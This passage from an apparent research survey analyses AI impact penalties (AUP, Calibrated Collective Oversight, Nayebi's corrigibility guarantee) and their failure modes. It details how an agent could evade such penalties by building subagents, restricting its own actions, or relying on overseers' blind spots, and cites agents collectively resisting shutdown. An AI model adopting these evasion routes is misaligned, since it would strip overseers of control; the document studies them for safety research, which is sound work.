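They compared AUP with four other agents. Two had no penalty and learned by the standard methods PPO and DQN. A third used AUP with a random formula in place of the compressed screen. The fourth, called Naive, had a penalty for cells that differed from their starting state.

The researchers trained and tested each agent on the same set of eight levels. They generally used four sets per task and up to five random seeds per set. An episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, or after 1,000 steps if it gets stuck.

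### The damage at the end of an episode

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. PPO is the most useful comparison, because the AUP agents also learned with PPO and differed mainly in having the penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | slightly higher | 28% |
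| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because this was the only task in which the level kept changing by itself. The Naive agent usually earned no reward there. But in the red-cell task, AUP prevented only a quarter of the damage, and Naive did much better. Nothing in those levels moves until the agent disturbs it, so the starting state is a good baseline. Naive also caused less damage than AUP in the levels with more green cells, although it earned less reward.

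Turner and colleagues contradict themselves about the random formula. They write that it did extremely poorly in the levels with spawners, but a few lines later they write that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48 per cent of PPO's side effects.

In the levels with more green cells, AUP's episodes lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472 for PPO. AUP caused about 62 per cent less damage than PPO per step, but because its episodes were 65 per cent longer, it caused only 37 per cent less per episode. Measuring only the damage per step would therefore overstate how much AUP reduced the total.

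The results also depended heavily on the settings and the levels. When Turner and colleagues varied the settings in the easiest task, the default version of AUP had a side-effect score of 2.19, just over half of PPO's 4.25. In the main comparison, AUP's score was 28 per cent of PPO's. When every training episode used a new level, the side-effect scores were 3.93 for AUP and 5.04 for PPO, and AUP's reward fell to 26.1, compared with 32.1 for PPO. An owner who sends an agent into unfamiliar places should probably expect a reduction in side effects closer to the smaller one seen with new levels.

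Using four auxiliary rewards instead of one didn't help either. The reward fell from 30.9 to 9.6 and the side-effect score rose to 3.77. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the side-effect score to 0.99 but also cut the reward by more than half.

When Turner announced his and his colleagues' results in a post, he mentioned a lot of variation between sets of levels and remained somewhat pessimistic about using impact penalties on artificial general intelligence. A reviewer of their paper asked what a given percentage reduction would mean in a more realistic setting. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner called the judgment that AUP avoids side effects reasonable but informal.

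### Penalties on steps, damage over episodes

In SafeLife, the penalty for each step was based on an arbitrary number computed from the screen, while the score measured damage to green cells at the end of an episode. The penalty reduced that damage even though nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered, which is good evidence for AUP. But Turner and colleagues report only the damage and not the penalties, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the summed penalty grew as fast as the total impact.

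There are reasons to expect it didn't always do so. Once an agent disturbs a pattern, the pattern keeps changing by itself, so the guarantee for closed rooms doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97, so an auxiliary reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 5 per cent of its value. The agent also freezes the eight cells around it. If it stood still beside a pattern that blinks on and off, it would interrupt the pattern without penalty, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

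The sum could also be too large. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how much attainable utility can differ between two states when the agent can get from each to the other. If each trip takes one step, the difference is at most 1, compared with a largest possible difference of about 33 at their discount factor. But in the worst case, the penalties for a thousand harmless moves could add up to 1,000, or 100 after weighting by a $\lambda$ of 0.1, which is about three times the reward for an episode. The actual penalties were presumably much smaller, since the agents kept working.

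Even a successful agent's damage adds up over many episodes. Turner and colleagues estimate that disturbing one green pattern raises the score by about 4, so a score of 2.19 corresponds to roughly half a pattern per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, such an agent would disturb about 5,500 patterns, compared with about 10,600 for PPO. In SafeLife this doesn't matter, because each episode starts with an undamaged level.

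### A penalty weight that follows the losses

In SafeLife, the penalty shaped the agent during training, and nothing checked its actions afterwards. Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), instead applies a penalty while the agent works. It is meant for agents more capable than the people or models that supervise them.

At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. A cautious default, $a_0$, is always among them. Overseers, which can be smaller language models, safety tests or anything else that produces a number, also score every action. With $q_i$ for the score from overseer $i$, AUP's penalty becomes

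$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

A harmful action only has to change some of the overseers' scores, so the overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. CCO chooses the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, and takes the default if there is a tie.

After the action, an observer records a loss $\ell_t$ between 0, for no harm, and 1. The owner has set a target $\alpha$ for the average loss, and CCO adjusts the penalty weight by

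$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose the target is 5 per cent and $\eta$ is 0.1. A loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless steps cancel one loss. The weight therefore holds steady when one step in twenty causes a loss.

The rule also makes SCALE unnecessary. If the overseers used scores ten times as large, the weight would settle at about a tenth of its former value.

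### Why the average approaches the target

The proof that CCO controls the average loss is short. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ steps gives

$$\lambda_T = \lambda_0 + \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

and rearranging gives the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

The average can therefore stay far above the target only if the weight keeps rising. It can't, because a large enough weight makes the agent choose the default everywhere. This happens once the weight reaches

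$$\bar\lambda = \max_{s,a}\frac{U(s,a) - U(s,a_0)}{\Delta(s,a)},$$

or zero, if that is larger. The maximum covers every proposed action other than the default.

Overman and Bayati assume that the default never causes a loss. At or above $\bar\lambda$, the loss is therefore zero and the weight doesn't rise. Below $\bar\lambda$, one step can raise it by at most $\eta$. If the weight starts no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, it never exceeds that value, so

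$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

The last term covers the start-up period, while CCO is still finding a suitable weight. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, the weight starts at zero, and the other settings are as before, the bound is 16 per cent after 100 steps and 5.11 per cent after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent has chosen to cause trouble.

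Overman and Bayati show that the start-up losses can happen by constructing a case with one harmful action, one safe default and a weight that starts too low. The agent takes the harmful action at every step until the weight has risen enough. With the numbers above, this means 11 losses in a row.

The proof also requires the overseers to distinguish the default from every other action. If they give a harmful action the same scores as the default, its penalty is zero and no weight can rule it out. If the scores differ only slightly, $\bar\lambda$ is very large and the start-up period is long.

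Delays and errors in observing losses weaken the bound. If reports of losses arrive up to 100 steps late, the bound allows up to 100 more losses in total. Random errors that average to zero matter less as the run gets longer, but the effect of a consistent bias persists. If an observer misses half of all losses, whatever the agent does, the true average will settle at about twice the target.

### Adventure games with a target rate

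Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. The main agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. At each step, the default was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The researchers ran two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, ten times each, with 100 steps per run.

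| Setting | *Hero*: violations | *Hero*: reward | *Pendragon*: violations | *Pendragon*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The measured rates were close to the targets, and the small excess at 5 per cent is expected from the start-up term after only 100 steps. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with a target of 15 per cent earned as much reward as the agent with no penalty. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 5 per cent reduced the reward by more than a quarter. Overman and Bayati also ran a coding experiment, in which weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger agent that sometimes had hidden instructions to misbehave. In that experiment, the measured rates were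 within about four percentage points of the targets.

The theorem requires each loss to be at most 1, but the loss in the games is a count of avoidable violations, out of 13 possible kinds, so a single action can have a loss above 1. This seems to have happened in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, where about six steps per run involved violations when the target was 5 per cent. If the loss at each of those steps had been at most 1, the weight's average peak could not have exceeded about 0.59, but it was 0.82. There were therefore probably more violations in total than the percentages suggest. Dividing each count by 13 would meet the theorem's requirement, but a target of 5 per cent would then allow an average of 0.65 violations per step.

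The loss also leaves out violations that the agent couldn't have avoided at that moment. This is fair when the story forces a bad choice on the player, but sometimes the agent's earlier choices led to it. If the agent agrees to join a robbery, every option on the next page may involve stealing, and the least harmful one gets a loss of zero. Like the stepwise baseline, the loss compares each action only with the alternatives still available.

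Sonnet both played the game and counted the deceptions, so any kind of deception it consistently failed to recognize would never raise the penalty weight.

### From a rate to a total

Multiplying the bound by the number of steps turns it into a limit on the total loss:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t \;\le\; \alpha T + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta} + 1.$$

The first term grows with the length of the run. A target of 5 per cent allows about 500 losses over 10,000 steps and about 50,000 over a million. If 1,000 copies each run for 10,000 steps with the same target, they can cause about 500,000 losses in total even if every copy meets it.

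Lowering the target has a limited effect because each copy has its own start-up period. To hold 1,000 copies to 500 losses in total, the owner would need a target of 0.005 per cent. With that target, the bound in the example above would still allow 11 start-up losses per copy, or 11,000 in total. Even if every copy began with the weight at $\bar\lambda$, the bound would allow one start-up loss per copy. The copies could share a single weight, but if they all act at once, 1,000 actions can happen before the weight changes.

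A target of zero does limit the total for one agent. The term $\alpha T$ disappears, and in the example the agent can cause at most 11 losses however long it runs. However, the weight never falls. Each loss or false alarm makes the agent permanently more cautious, and eventually it may do nothing but take the default action. With any target above zero, harmless steps gradually restore the agent's freedom, much as a budget does when it resets.

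A long harmless period can make the agent dangerous. In the general version of CCO, the weight has no lower limit. If no harmful option comes up for 10,000 steps, the weight in the example falls from 0 to −50, and a negative weight rewards the agent for actions that the overseers score differently from the default. The agent could then cause 537 losses in a row before the weight climbed back to $\bar\lambda$, and the average would still satisfy the bound. In the coding experiment, Overman and Bayati didn't let the weight fall below zero. With that floor, the bound still holds, and the longest such run in the example is 11 losses.

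A loss rate also depends on what counts as one loss. Overman and Bayati compared CCO with fixed-weight AUP in a small simulated world where an agent crosses cells inhabited by animals. A step that harmed one or more animals counted as a loss of 1. Over runs of 1,000 steps, AUP caused a loss on 22.5 per cent of steps and CCO on 22.9 per cent, while CCO earned more reward. In two shorter demonstrations, one in summer and one in winter, the combined harm was 107 for AUP and 116 for CCO. CCO did less harm than AUP in summer, when animals were plentiful, but nearly three times as much in winter. The researchers consider this the right trade-off, because each winter cell holds fewer animals and the agent gets more done.

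An average is a poor safeguard against very large harms. If a loss of 1 represents a ruined building, a target of 5 per cent allows 500 ruined buildings in 10,000 steps. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that CCO is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately for those.

The count also includes only losses that an observer attributes to a particular action. If 1,000 copies take actions that are harmless alone but damaging together, each copy can record a loss of zero, and all 1,000 penalty weights will fall.

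## An agent that builds another agent

An impact penalty applies to one agent's actions. If that agent builds or starts another agent, called a subagent, the subagent may be able to act without penalty. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong showed how this could happen under AUP. The original agent does nothing for the rest of the run and incurs no penalty, however much the subagent changes.

### A robot, a red button and a row of teleporters

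*Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot in a very long corridor. Its task is to get a robot onto a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport to any square from then on. This ability stands for becoming very powerful, which the penalty is supposed to prevent.

The only auxiliary reward is 1 for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. If the nearest teleporter is $k$ moves away, the attainable utility is $\gamma^{k+1}$, because the robot needs $k$ moves and one jump. At the start $k$ is 2, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, chosen here for illustration, the attainable utility is 0.729. A step towards the teleporter raises it to 0.81, a penalty of 0.081, and a step away lowers it to 0.656, a penalty of 0.073. If the penalty weight is large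 enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and never uses one.

If the parts for a second robot are within reach, the first robot can build it without incurring a penalty. While the first robot assembles the parts, it stays two moves from a teleporter, which is still its fastest way to the red button, so its attainable utility never changes. It then does nothing forever. The second robot, which the penalty does not restrict, enters a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. Armstrong calculates that the first robot prefers this plan if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the second robot.

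### Three questions about the penalty

Armstrong divides the problem into three questions: how small the penalty for building a subagent could be, how large it would be in practice at each step of building it, and what limits would remain on the subagent afterwards.

Armstrong assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action, and shows that the penalty can be zero. AUP compares two attainable utilities, both of which assume that the agent will do its best for the auxiliary reward $R$ from the next step on. The agent never actually does this. A subagent that can observe the original agent could therefore be built to help or hinder it just enough to leave its attainable utility unchanged if it pursued $R$, and to behave differently otherwise. The penalty depends only on the first behaviour, which never occurs. Adding more auxiliary rewards makes the subagent harder to design,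 but it has to balance only the one that the original is pursuing at the time.

Armstrong considers the second question the weakest point of the argument. The corridor example proves that an agent can build a subagent without penalty in one simple world. For other worlds, Armstrong argues only that nobody has shown this to be impossible, so a superintelligent agent could probably manage it in most situations. Construction normally uses materials and time, and a half-built machine that the agent could still use for any purpose may raise the agent's attainable utility. But even if building a subagent incurs some penalty, so does nearly any useful action, and the agent has a reason to build one whenever the penalty is smaller than for doing the job itself.

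The answer to the third question depends on the baseline. The stepwise baseline never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. So if the penalty measures effects only one step ahead, the subagent can do anything without penalty after its first turn or two.

### Can cheap actions add up without limit?

One reader drew from Armstrong's argument the more general conclusion that an agent could have an arbitrarily large impact through a long enough series of actions, each with a penalty smaller than its reward. The reader also concluded that the agent would have an incentive to do this, because its net gains would add up to infinity.

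Such a penalty doesn't make the agent stop. Like the factory robot, it gains a little from every round, although discounting keeps its expected gain finite. But in a closed room, with a fixed unit, the penalties add up to at least the total impact, by the triangle inequality. A designer who added them up would therefore notice the problem, and a cap on the sum would stop the agent.

A subagent can keep changing the world after the original agent stops acting and its penalties end. Suppose the subagent lowers the original agent's attainable utility by 0.001 at each of 500 steps, for a total impact of 0.5. The stepwise baseline compares the original agent's action at each step with doing nothing. Since the original agent did nothing, its penalties for these steps sum to zero. The inequality doesn't apply because the world now changes even when the penalized agent doesn't act.

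A designer could catch these losses by comparing the world with one in which the original agent never acted. But attainable utility measures only what one particular agent can achieve. The second robot in the corridor can teleport anywhere, while the first may be as far from the red button as it was at the start. In that case, the total impact measured by the first robot's attainable utility is zero. The inequality holds, since zero is no greater than zero, but it is useless because the measure leaves out what the second robot can do.

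### Why the designer can't simply count the subagent's abilities

In another of Armstrong's gridworlds, a robot starts eight moves from a red button and incurs a penalty if it gets any closer. It can reach its goal by a winding route of 28 moves, while a subagent could take a direct route of nine. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for the red button starts at 0.43. A subagent next to the button could reach it in one move, which would be worth 0.9. The robot's own attainable utility is still 0.43, so there is no penalty.

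To fix this, the designer could include the subagent's attainable utility in the penalty, but would then have to define "subagent". Armstrong points out that the robot could instead use a machine that makes no choices, or even a boulder that rolls past the button. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn, and it is hard to say how a machine with fixed programming differs from a boulder.

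The robot does have to give up some control over the subagent. If it could order the subagent onto the red button, the robot's attainable utility would rise to 0.9, and it would incur a penalty of 0.47. AUP therefore still penalizes the robot for building a powerful subagent that obeys it, but not for building one that ignores such orders.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the related problem of ensuring that an agent that accepts correction builds only agents that also accept it. Its solution penalizes the creation of any other kind of agent and extends the requirement to agents that those agents build. The analysis assumes that the actions that create the wrong kind of agent are known, but Armstrong's boulder suggests that listing them could be the hardest part.

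### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

Under the inaction baseline, the penalty continues after the original agent stops, so the subagent must keep the original's attainable utility close to what it would have been if the original had never acted. If the subagent headed for the red button, the original could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting, and its attainable utility would rise. The subagent must avoid carrying out the auxiliary goals, but it can gain the power to carry them out. Since AUP was meant to limit power, Armstrong concludes that a subagent defeats most of AUP's purpose.

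Relative reachability works better because it penalizes lost options. If a subagent breaks both vases in the two-vase room, the original agent can reach only one of the four states, and the inaction baseline gives it a penalty of 0.75 at every later step. Armstrong gives a similar example in which the robot has to give its own legs to the subagent. The robot starts 15 moves from the red button, so without legs its attainable utility falls from about 0.21 to zero. It avoids this penalty only if the subagent remains available to press the button when the robot orders it to. Relative reachability doesn't stop the subagent from becoming powerful, but it wasn't designed to stop the original agent from becoming powerful either.

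The stepwise baseline loses both kinds of protection unless the designer adds inaction rollouts, which forecast what happens while the original agent does nothing. Once the subagent is running, the original agent really does nothing, so the subagent can't behave well in the forecast and badly in reality. From its creation on, the subagent faces much the same limits as under the inaction baseline, as far ahead as the forecast extends.

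| Baseline | Limits on the subagent under AUP | Limits under relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, one step ahead | None after the first turn or two | None after the first turn or two |
| Stepwise with inaction rollouts | Few limits on power | Must preserve the original agent's options within the forecast |
| Inaction | Few limits on power | Must preserve the original agent's options |

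The inaction baseline is therefore the safest of these baselines against subagents, but it also gives the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

### Turner's replies

Turner had considered successors two years earlier. According to *Towards a New Impact Measure*, AUP penalizes creating a high-impact successor about as much as being a high-impact agent, because the penalty doesn't depend on which agent is responsible. Turner told a reader that the agent might be penalized for the successor's entire expected impact when switching it on, in addition to the penalty for building it.

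This is convincing for an ordinary successor. Suppose a successor would use up all the steel in a factory, lowering the original agent's attainable utility from 0.6 to 0.1. The 2018 penalty includes effects up to the end of the plan, so it is 0.5 whether the agent uses the steel itself or builds a machine that will. But Armstrong's subagent is designed to leave the original agent's attainable utility unchanged, so there is no expected impact to penalize.

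Turner expected intent verification, the proposed check on actions that don't help the agent's goal, to rule out such designs, because an agent with no penalty to avoid would have no reason to build special restraints into a subagent. Armstrong replied that a genuinely cautious plan also includes steps that an unrestricted agent would not take, such as going around a baby instead of over it, so the check might not distinguish caution from evasion. Turner answered that the check only requires a step to be better than doing nothing, which a cautious step can be, but left open how often this would be true.

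Another reader objected that a useful subagent would itself count as impact. If a helper raises the agent's attainable utility for some auxiliary reward from 0.4 to 0.7, the penalty for building it is 0.3. Using scarce parts on a general-purpose helper could also add a penalty, if the agent could have used them to build a better specialist for each auxiliary goal. Armstrong accepted that most subagents would have an impact, but the question was whether the agent could design one that didn't. The objection is therefore least reassuring for very capable agents, which are the ones impact penalties are supposed to restrain.

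Turner later switched to using the agent's own reward, partly because of this problem. A subagent could then keep the measured ability low only by hindering the goal it was built to serve. Armstrong, using a point first raised by Ofer, found that the agent could still make pausing the construction for a turn worth as much as continuing. Continuing then brings no measured gain over the no-op, so it incurs no penalty. Turner thought better design would probably solve this, but acknowledged that the problem had survived every other improvement.

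Armstrong traces the weakness to an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, which it can do without building a subagent. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

### Nayebi's guarantee

A designer could require every new agent to have the same safeguards as the agent that created it, instead of trying to detect dangerous subagents. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a guarantee that relies on this requirement. Corrigible agents accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, which reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and doing its task. The weights are meant to be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a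 breach of the other four.

The low-impact term is a form of AUP for an agent that can't observe the whole state of the world:

$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u_i(S)] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i(S)]\Big|.$$

Here $b'$ is the agent's belief about the state after its action, $b_\varnothing$ is its belief about what the state would have been if it had done nothing, and each $u_i$ gives the state a value between 0 and 1. In the 2025 version, $b_\varnothing$ is the agent's current belief, which assumes that the world doesn't change when the agent does nothing. Nayebi's 2026 version uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

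The $u_i$ can describe the world directly, such as whether the off-switch works, so they don't have to depend on what one agent could achieve. But the comparison covers only one step. Nayebi describes it as a check on reversibility, not an estimate of long-run impact. If a $u_i$ measures whether a vase is whole, putting the vase on a slow conveyor belt incurs no penalty, because the vase is still whole one step later.

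The theorem covers $T$ rounds in which an agent works with a human and can create other agents. The agent fails if it ever acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or takes an action with a non-zero impact penalty. The probability of failure satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon_\gamma\, C_\Delta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}, \qquad \varepsilon_\gamma = \varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

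The number $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in its learned rewards. $C_\Delta$ increases as the safety margins between the weights shrink.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. The reward error must stay below $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ in every possible history, but the abstract mentions only mean-squared error, which can be small even when some errors are large. The safety margins must exceed the greatest possible effect on all later rewards, and every new agent must inherit the five terms and their weights.

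### How the bound grows

If learning and planning are perfect, the bound is zero for a run of any length. Otherwise the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, because a failure at step $t$ lowers the agent's discounted total by only $\gamma^t$ times as much as a failure at the start. A plan whose discounted total is very close to the best possible can therefore still fail badly late in the run.

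The required margins make this worse by forcing the discount factor $\gamma$ to be very small. The appendix to the 2025 version puts the limit at 1/3 when the smallest non-zero impact penalty is 1, and suggests limiting the size of rewards if $\gamma$ is higher. But the low-impact weight $\alpha_4$ must be smaller than the three weights above it. Its margin is at most $\alpha_4$, while the possible effect on later rewards is more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The other conditions lower the limit to 1/11. Limiting every round's reward to the same range wouldn't allow a $\gamma$ of 1/2 or more either, since one round could never outweigh the worst case for all later rounds.

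The bound multiplies the errors by the sum shown in the table. The second row uses a more common discount factor, although the theorem's conditions rule it out.

| Discount factor | 10 steps | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 2.6 billion | $7 \times 10^{19}$ | about $10^{1040}$ |
| 0.99 | 10 | 22 | 2.3 million |

A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. At a discount factor of 1/11, the combined error $\varepsilon_\gamma C_\Delta$ would have to be below about one in 2.6 billion for the theorem's bound to be informative after ten steps.

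The theorem also includes a meter of lost human control, from 0 to 1. If the agent doesn't fail in any of the ways listed above, the probability that the meter ever exceeds $\lambda$ in $T$ steps is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For $\lambda = 0.5$, this bound is 98.8 per cent after ten steps and 99.99 per cent after 1,000. The bound stays below 1, as Nayebi says, but it allows loss of control to be almost certain.

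Very small impact penalties also cause a problem. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest non-zero penalty is 0.001, the low-impact weight has to be more than 2,000 times the task weight, and the limit on $\gamma$ falls to about 0.0001. Nayebi suggests rounding every penalty up to a multiple of some larger unit, which is cautious. The suggested alternative is to ignore penalties below a margin, but with one auxiliary utility and a margin of 0.01, an agent could then lower that utility from 1 to 0 in 100 steps without any penalty.

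### More agents than the theorem counts

The bound has no term for the number of agents created. If the theorem applied separately to each agent, the probability that at least one fails would be at most the sum of their individual bounds. If each bound were 0.1 per cent, the sum for 1,000 agents would be 100 per cent. Starting from one agent, if every agent created another in each round, there would be 1,024 after ten rounds.

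For an inherited penalty to restrict a new agent, its terms would also have to refer to that agent's own actions and off-switch. Armstrong's subagent can have exactly the same goal as the original agent, including the penalty, and still be almost unrestricted if the penalty refers to the original's abilities.

Nayebi's guarantee covers agents created through a special command that passes on the five terms. An agent that could write and run ordinary programs might create another without using that command, and no general method can check every program for this. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible (the halting problem).

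Even if every new agent inherits the right terms and is safe on its own, the group may not be safe. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents who would each accept shutdown on their own can resist it collectively once they respond to one another's strategies.

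## Two AIs that each look harmless

Designers can measure one AI's marginal effect by comparing the world with and without it, assuming either that every other AI is off or that every other AI is on. Two thought experiments by Armstrong show that under either assumption, every AI's measured effect can be zero even though the AIs together change a great deal.

### Aiming a laser in two halves

The first thought experiment began as a way to make low-impact AIs more useful. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it, but they need an AI to work out where to aim. Saving the planet is an enormous change, so an AI with a strict impact penalty would not help. Armstrong's first solution, in *Reduced impact AI*, was to exempt one output channel from the penalty. The AI could then affect the future only through the coordinates it sent. This gets the laser aimed,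 but the penalty no longer limits any harm the message itself might do.

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the exemption by using two AIs, Alice, which supplies the x-coordinate, and Bob, which supplies the y-coordinate. A separate signal starts each AI, and each signal has a tiny chance of failing. Alice's designers make it indifferent to whatever happens if Bob is on, so it plans only for the case where Bob is off. In that case, its goal is to output the correct x-coordinate while keeping its impact low, and it can do both because the laser misses without the right y-coordinate. Alice therefore outputs the correct x-coordinate, and Bob outputs the correct y-coordinate by the same reasoning. If each signal fails once in a thousand times, both AIs are on 99.8 per cent of the time, and the laser hits the asteroid.

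The penalty is still supposed to prevent other large effects. If Alice escaped and took over the world's factories, that would be a large impact even with Bob off, so the penalty would count it in full.

Alice doesn't need to have false beliefs about Bob. In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong explains how designers can get the same behaviour by changing an AI's utility function. Let $Y$ be the event that Bob starts, and let $U$ be Alice's utility, including the impact penalty. When Alice compares actions $a$ and $b$, the difference in expected utility is

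$$P(Y)\big[U(a|Y) - U(b|Y)\big] + P(\neg Y)\big[U(a|\neg Y) - U(b|\neg Y)\big].$$

If the designers multiply $U$ by zero in every world where Bob is on, the first term disappears. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, the second term is a thousandth of the difference between the two actions when Bob is off. That factor applies to every comparison, so it doesn't change which action Alice prefers. Alice therefore acts as if Bob were off, even though she believes that Bob is almost certainly on.

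This works only if Alice can't affect whether Bob starts. Suppose the correct coordinate gives Alice a utility of 1 if Bob is off and, after the multiplication, 0 if Bob is on. Alice would gain by blocking Bob's signal. The designers could remove this motive by adding 1 to Alice's utility whenever Bob is on, but in general the right constant depends on Alice's probability estimates. Two expectations that start out equal can also become unequal after an earlier event, such as someone betting on whether Bob will start.

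A reader of the original proposal showed that the same trick works for a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose people want the answer to question $Q$. They also pick an unimportant question $H$ that AIs can answer and people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob answers $H$, while Alice reports only whether the answers to $Q$ and $H$ differ. Each AI assumes the other's output will be a coin flip. People learn nothing about $Q$ from either output alone, but they can work out the answer from both.

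### Objections to the laser design

Several readers wondered whether the second AI was necessary. If designers can make Alice act as if something false were true, they could ask for the x-coordinate and have Alice ignore the possibility that the laser will hit. Armstrong replied that the aim was to avoid defining difficult concepts. "Deflect the asteroid without any other undue impact" is hard to define, whereas a general notion of low impact seems easier to define, and a false assumption easier still.

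Another reader pointed out that Alice would have to account for the chance that the laser gets the correct y-coordinate some other way. This objection seems manageable. If Bob's failure left the laser at one of a thousand random settings, Alice's coordinate would raise the chance of a hit by about 0.001. If giving the correct coordinate has a utility of 1 and deflecting the asteroid has an impact of 1, Alice would still help at any penalty weight below about 1,000.

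The asteroid itself causes a more serious problem. Alice considers only worlds where Bob is off and the asteroid hits, so many later effects of Alice's actions never occur in them. One reader imagined an AI that starts a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, recruiting only people who won't want their money back before the collision. Alice calculates that the scheme does little harm because the collision comes before the losses, but in reality the asteroid misses and the investors lose their money.

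The coordinates might also be less safe than they look. In a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy objected that if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, a "correct" x-coordinate could influence the world in some way that nobody intended. If people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could give the problem to a safe system that only does mathematics.

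Armstrong and Levinstein say their design fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Each robot would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move. It would look for a complicated explanation of what it saw, and its behaviour would become unpredictable.

Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI turn its idea of low impact into general rules for a robot, such as not taking over the world. They hoped that a robot following these rules would behave well whether or not the other AI was on. But a rule can be harmless in one case and terrible in the other, such as a rule under which a nuclear war starts only if the other AI is on. Alice's penalty covers only the worlds in which Bob is off, so it doesn't rule this out. People can see that such a rule is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to define what makes it so.

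In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to exclude such rules by letting a robot's goals refer only to events whose probability changes by at most a factor of 100 between worlds where the other AI is off and worlds where it is on. A robot is extremely unlikely to meet another robot aiming the laser if the other AI is off, so its goals can't refer to such a meeting. They can refer to the asteroid hitting Earth, because in this version a well-aimed laser reduces the chance of a collision only about tenfold.

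One reader asked about a robot whose goal is to build a machine with a particular program. The program could mention the other AI even though the goal doesn't. Armstrong's answer led him to admit that a hundredfold increase in probability is not safe for something like nuclear war. If the chance of war were 0.5 per cent, the limit would allow it to rise to 50 per cent.

Armstrong then suggested a limit of 2, with an exception for the asteroid missing Earth. Each AI in a series might slightly shift the chance of a wanted event, but Armstrong didn't know how to stop the AIs from shifting the chances of unwanted events too. For example, seven AIs that each doubled the chance of war would raise it from 0.5 to 64 per cent. Armstrong was not sure that the overall idea was sound.

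### Two AIs that back each other up

The second thought experiment reverses the assumption. Arbital's *Low impact*, which credits the problem to Armstrong, describes two AIs that share a task. If one fails to do its part, the other takes over the whole task. Each compares the outcome if it works with the outcome if it does nothing, and concludes that its own impact is negligible because the other AI would finish the job anyway.

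Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to drain a marsh. Each runs half the pumps but could drain the whole marsh alone. If either stops, the other will drain it, so both can keep pumping without a penalty until the marsh is gone.

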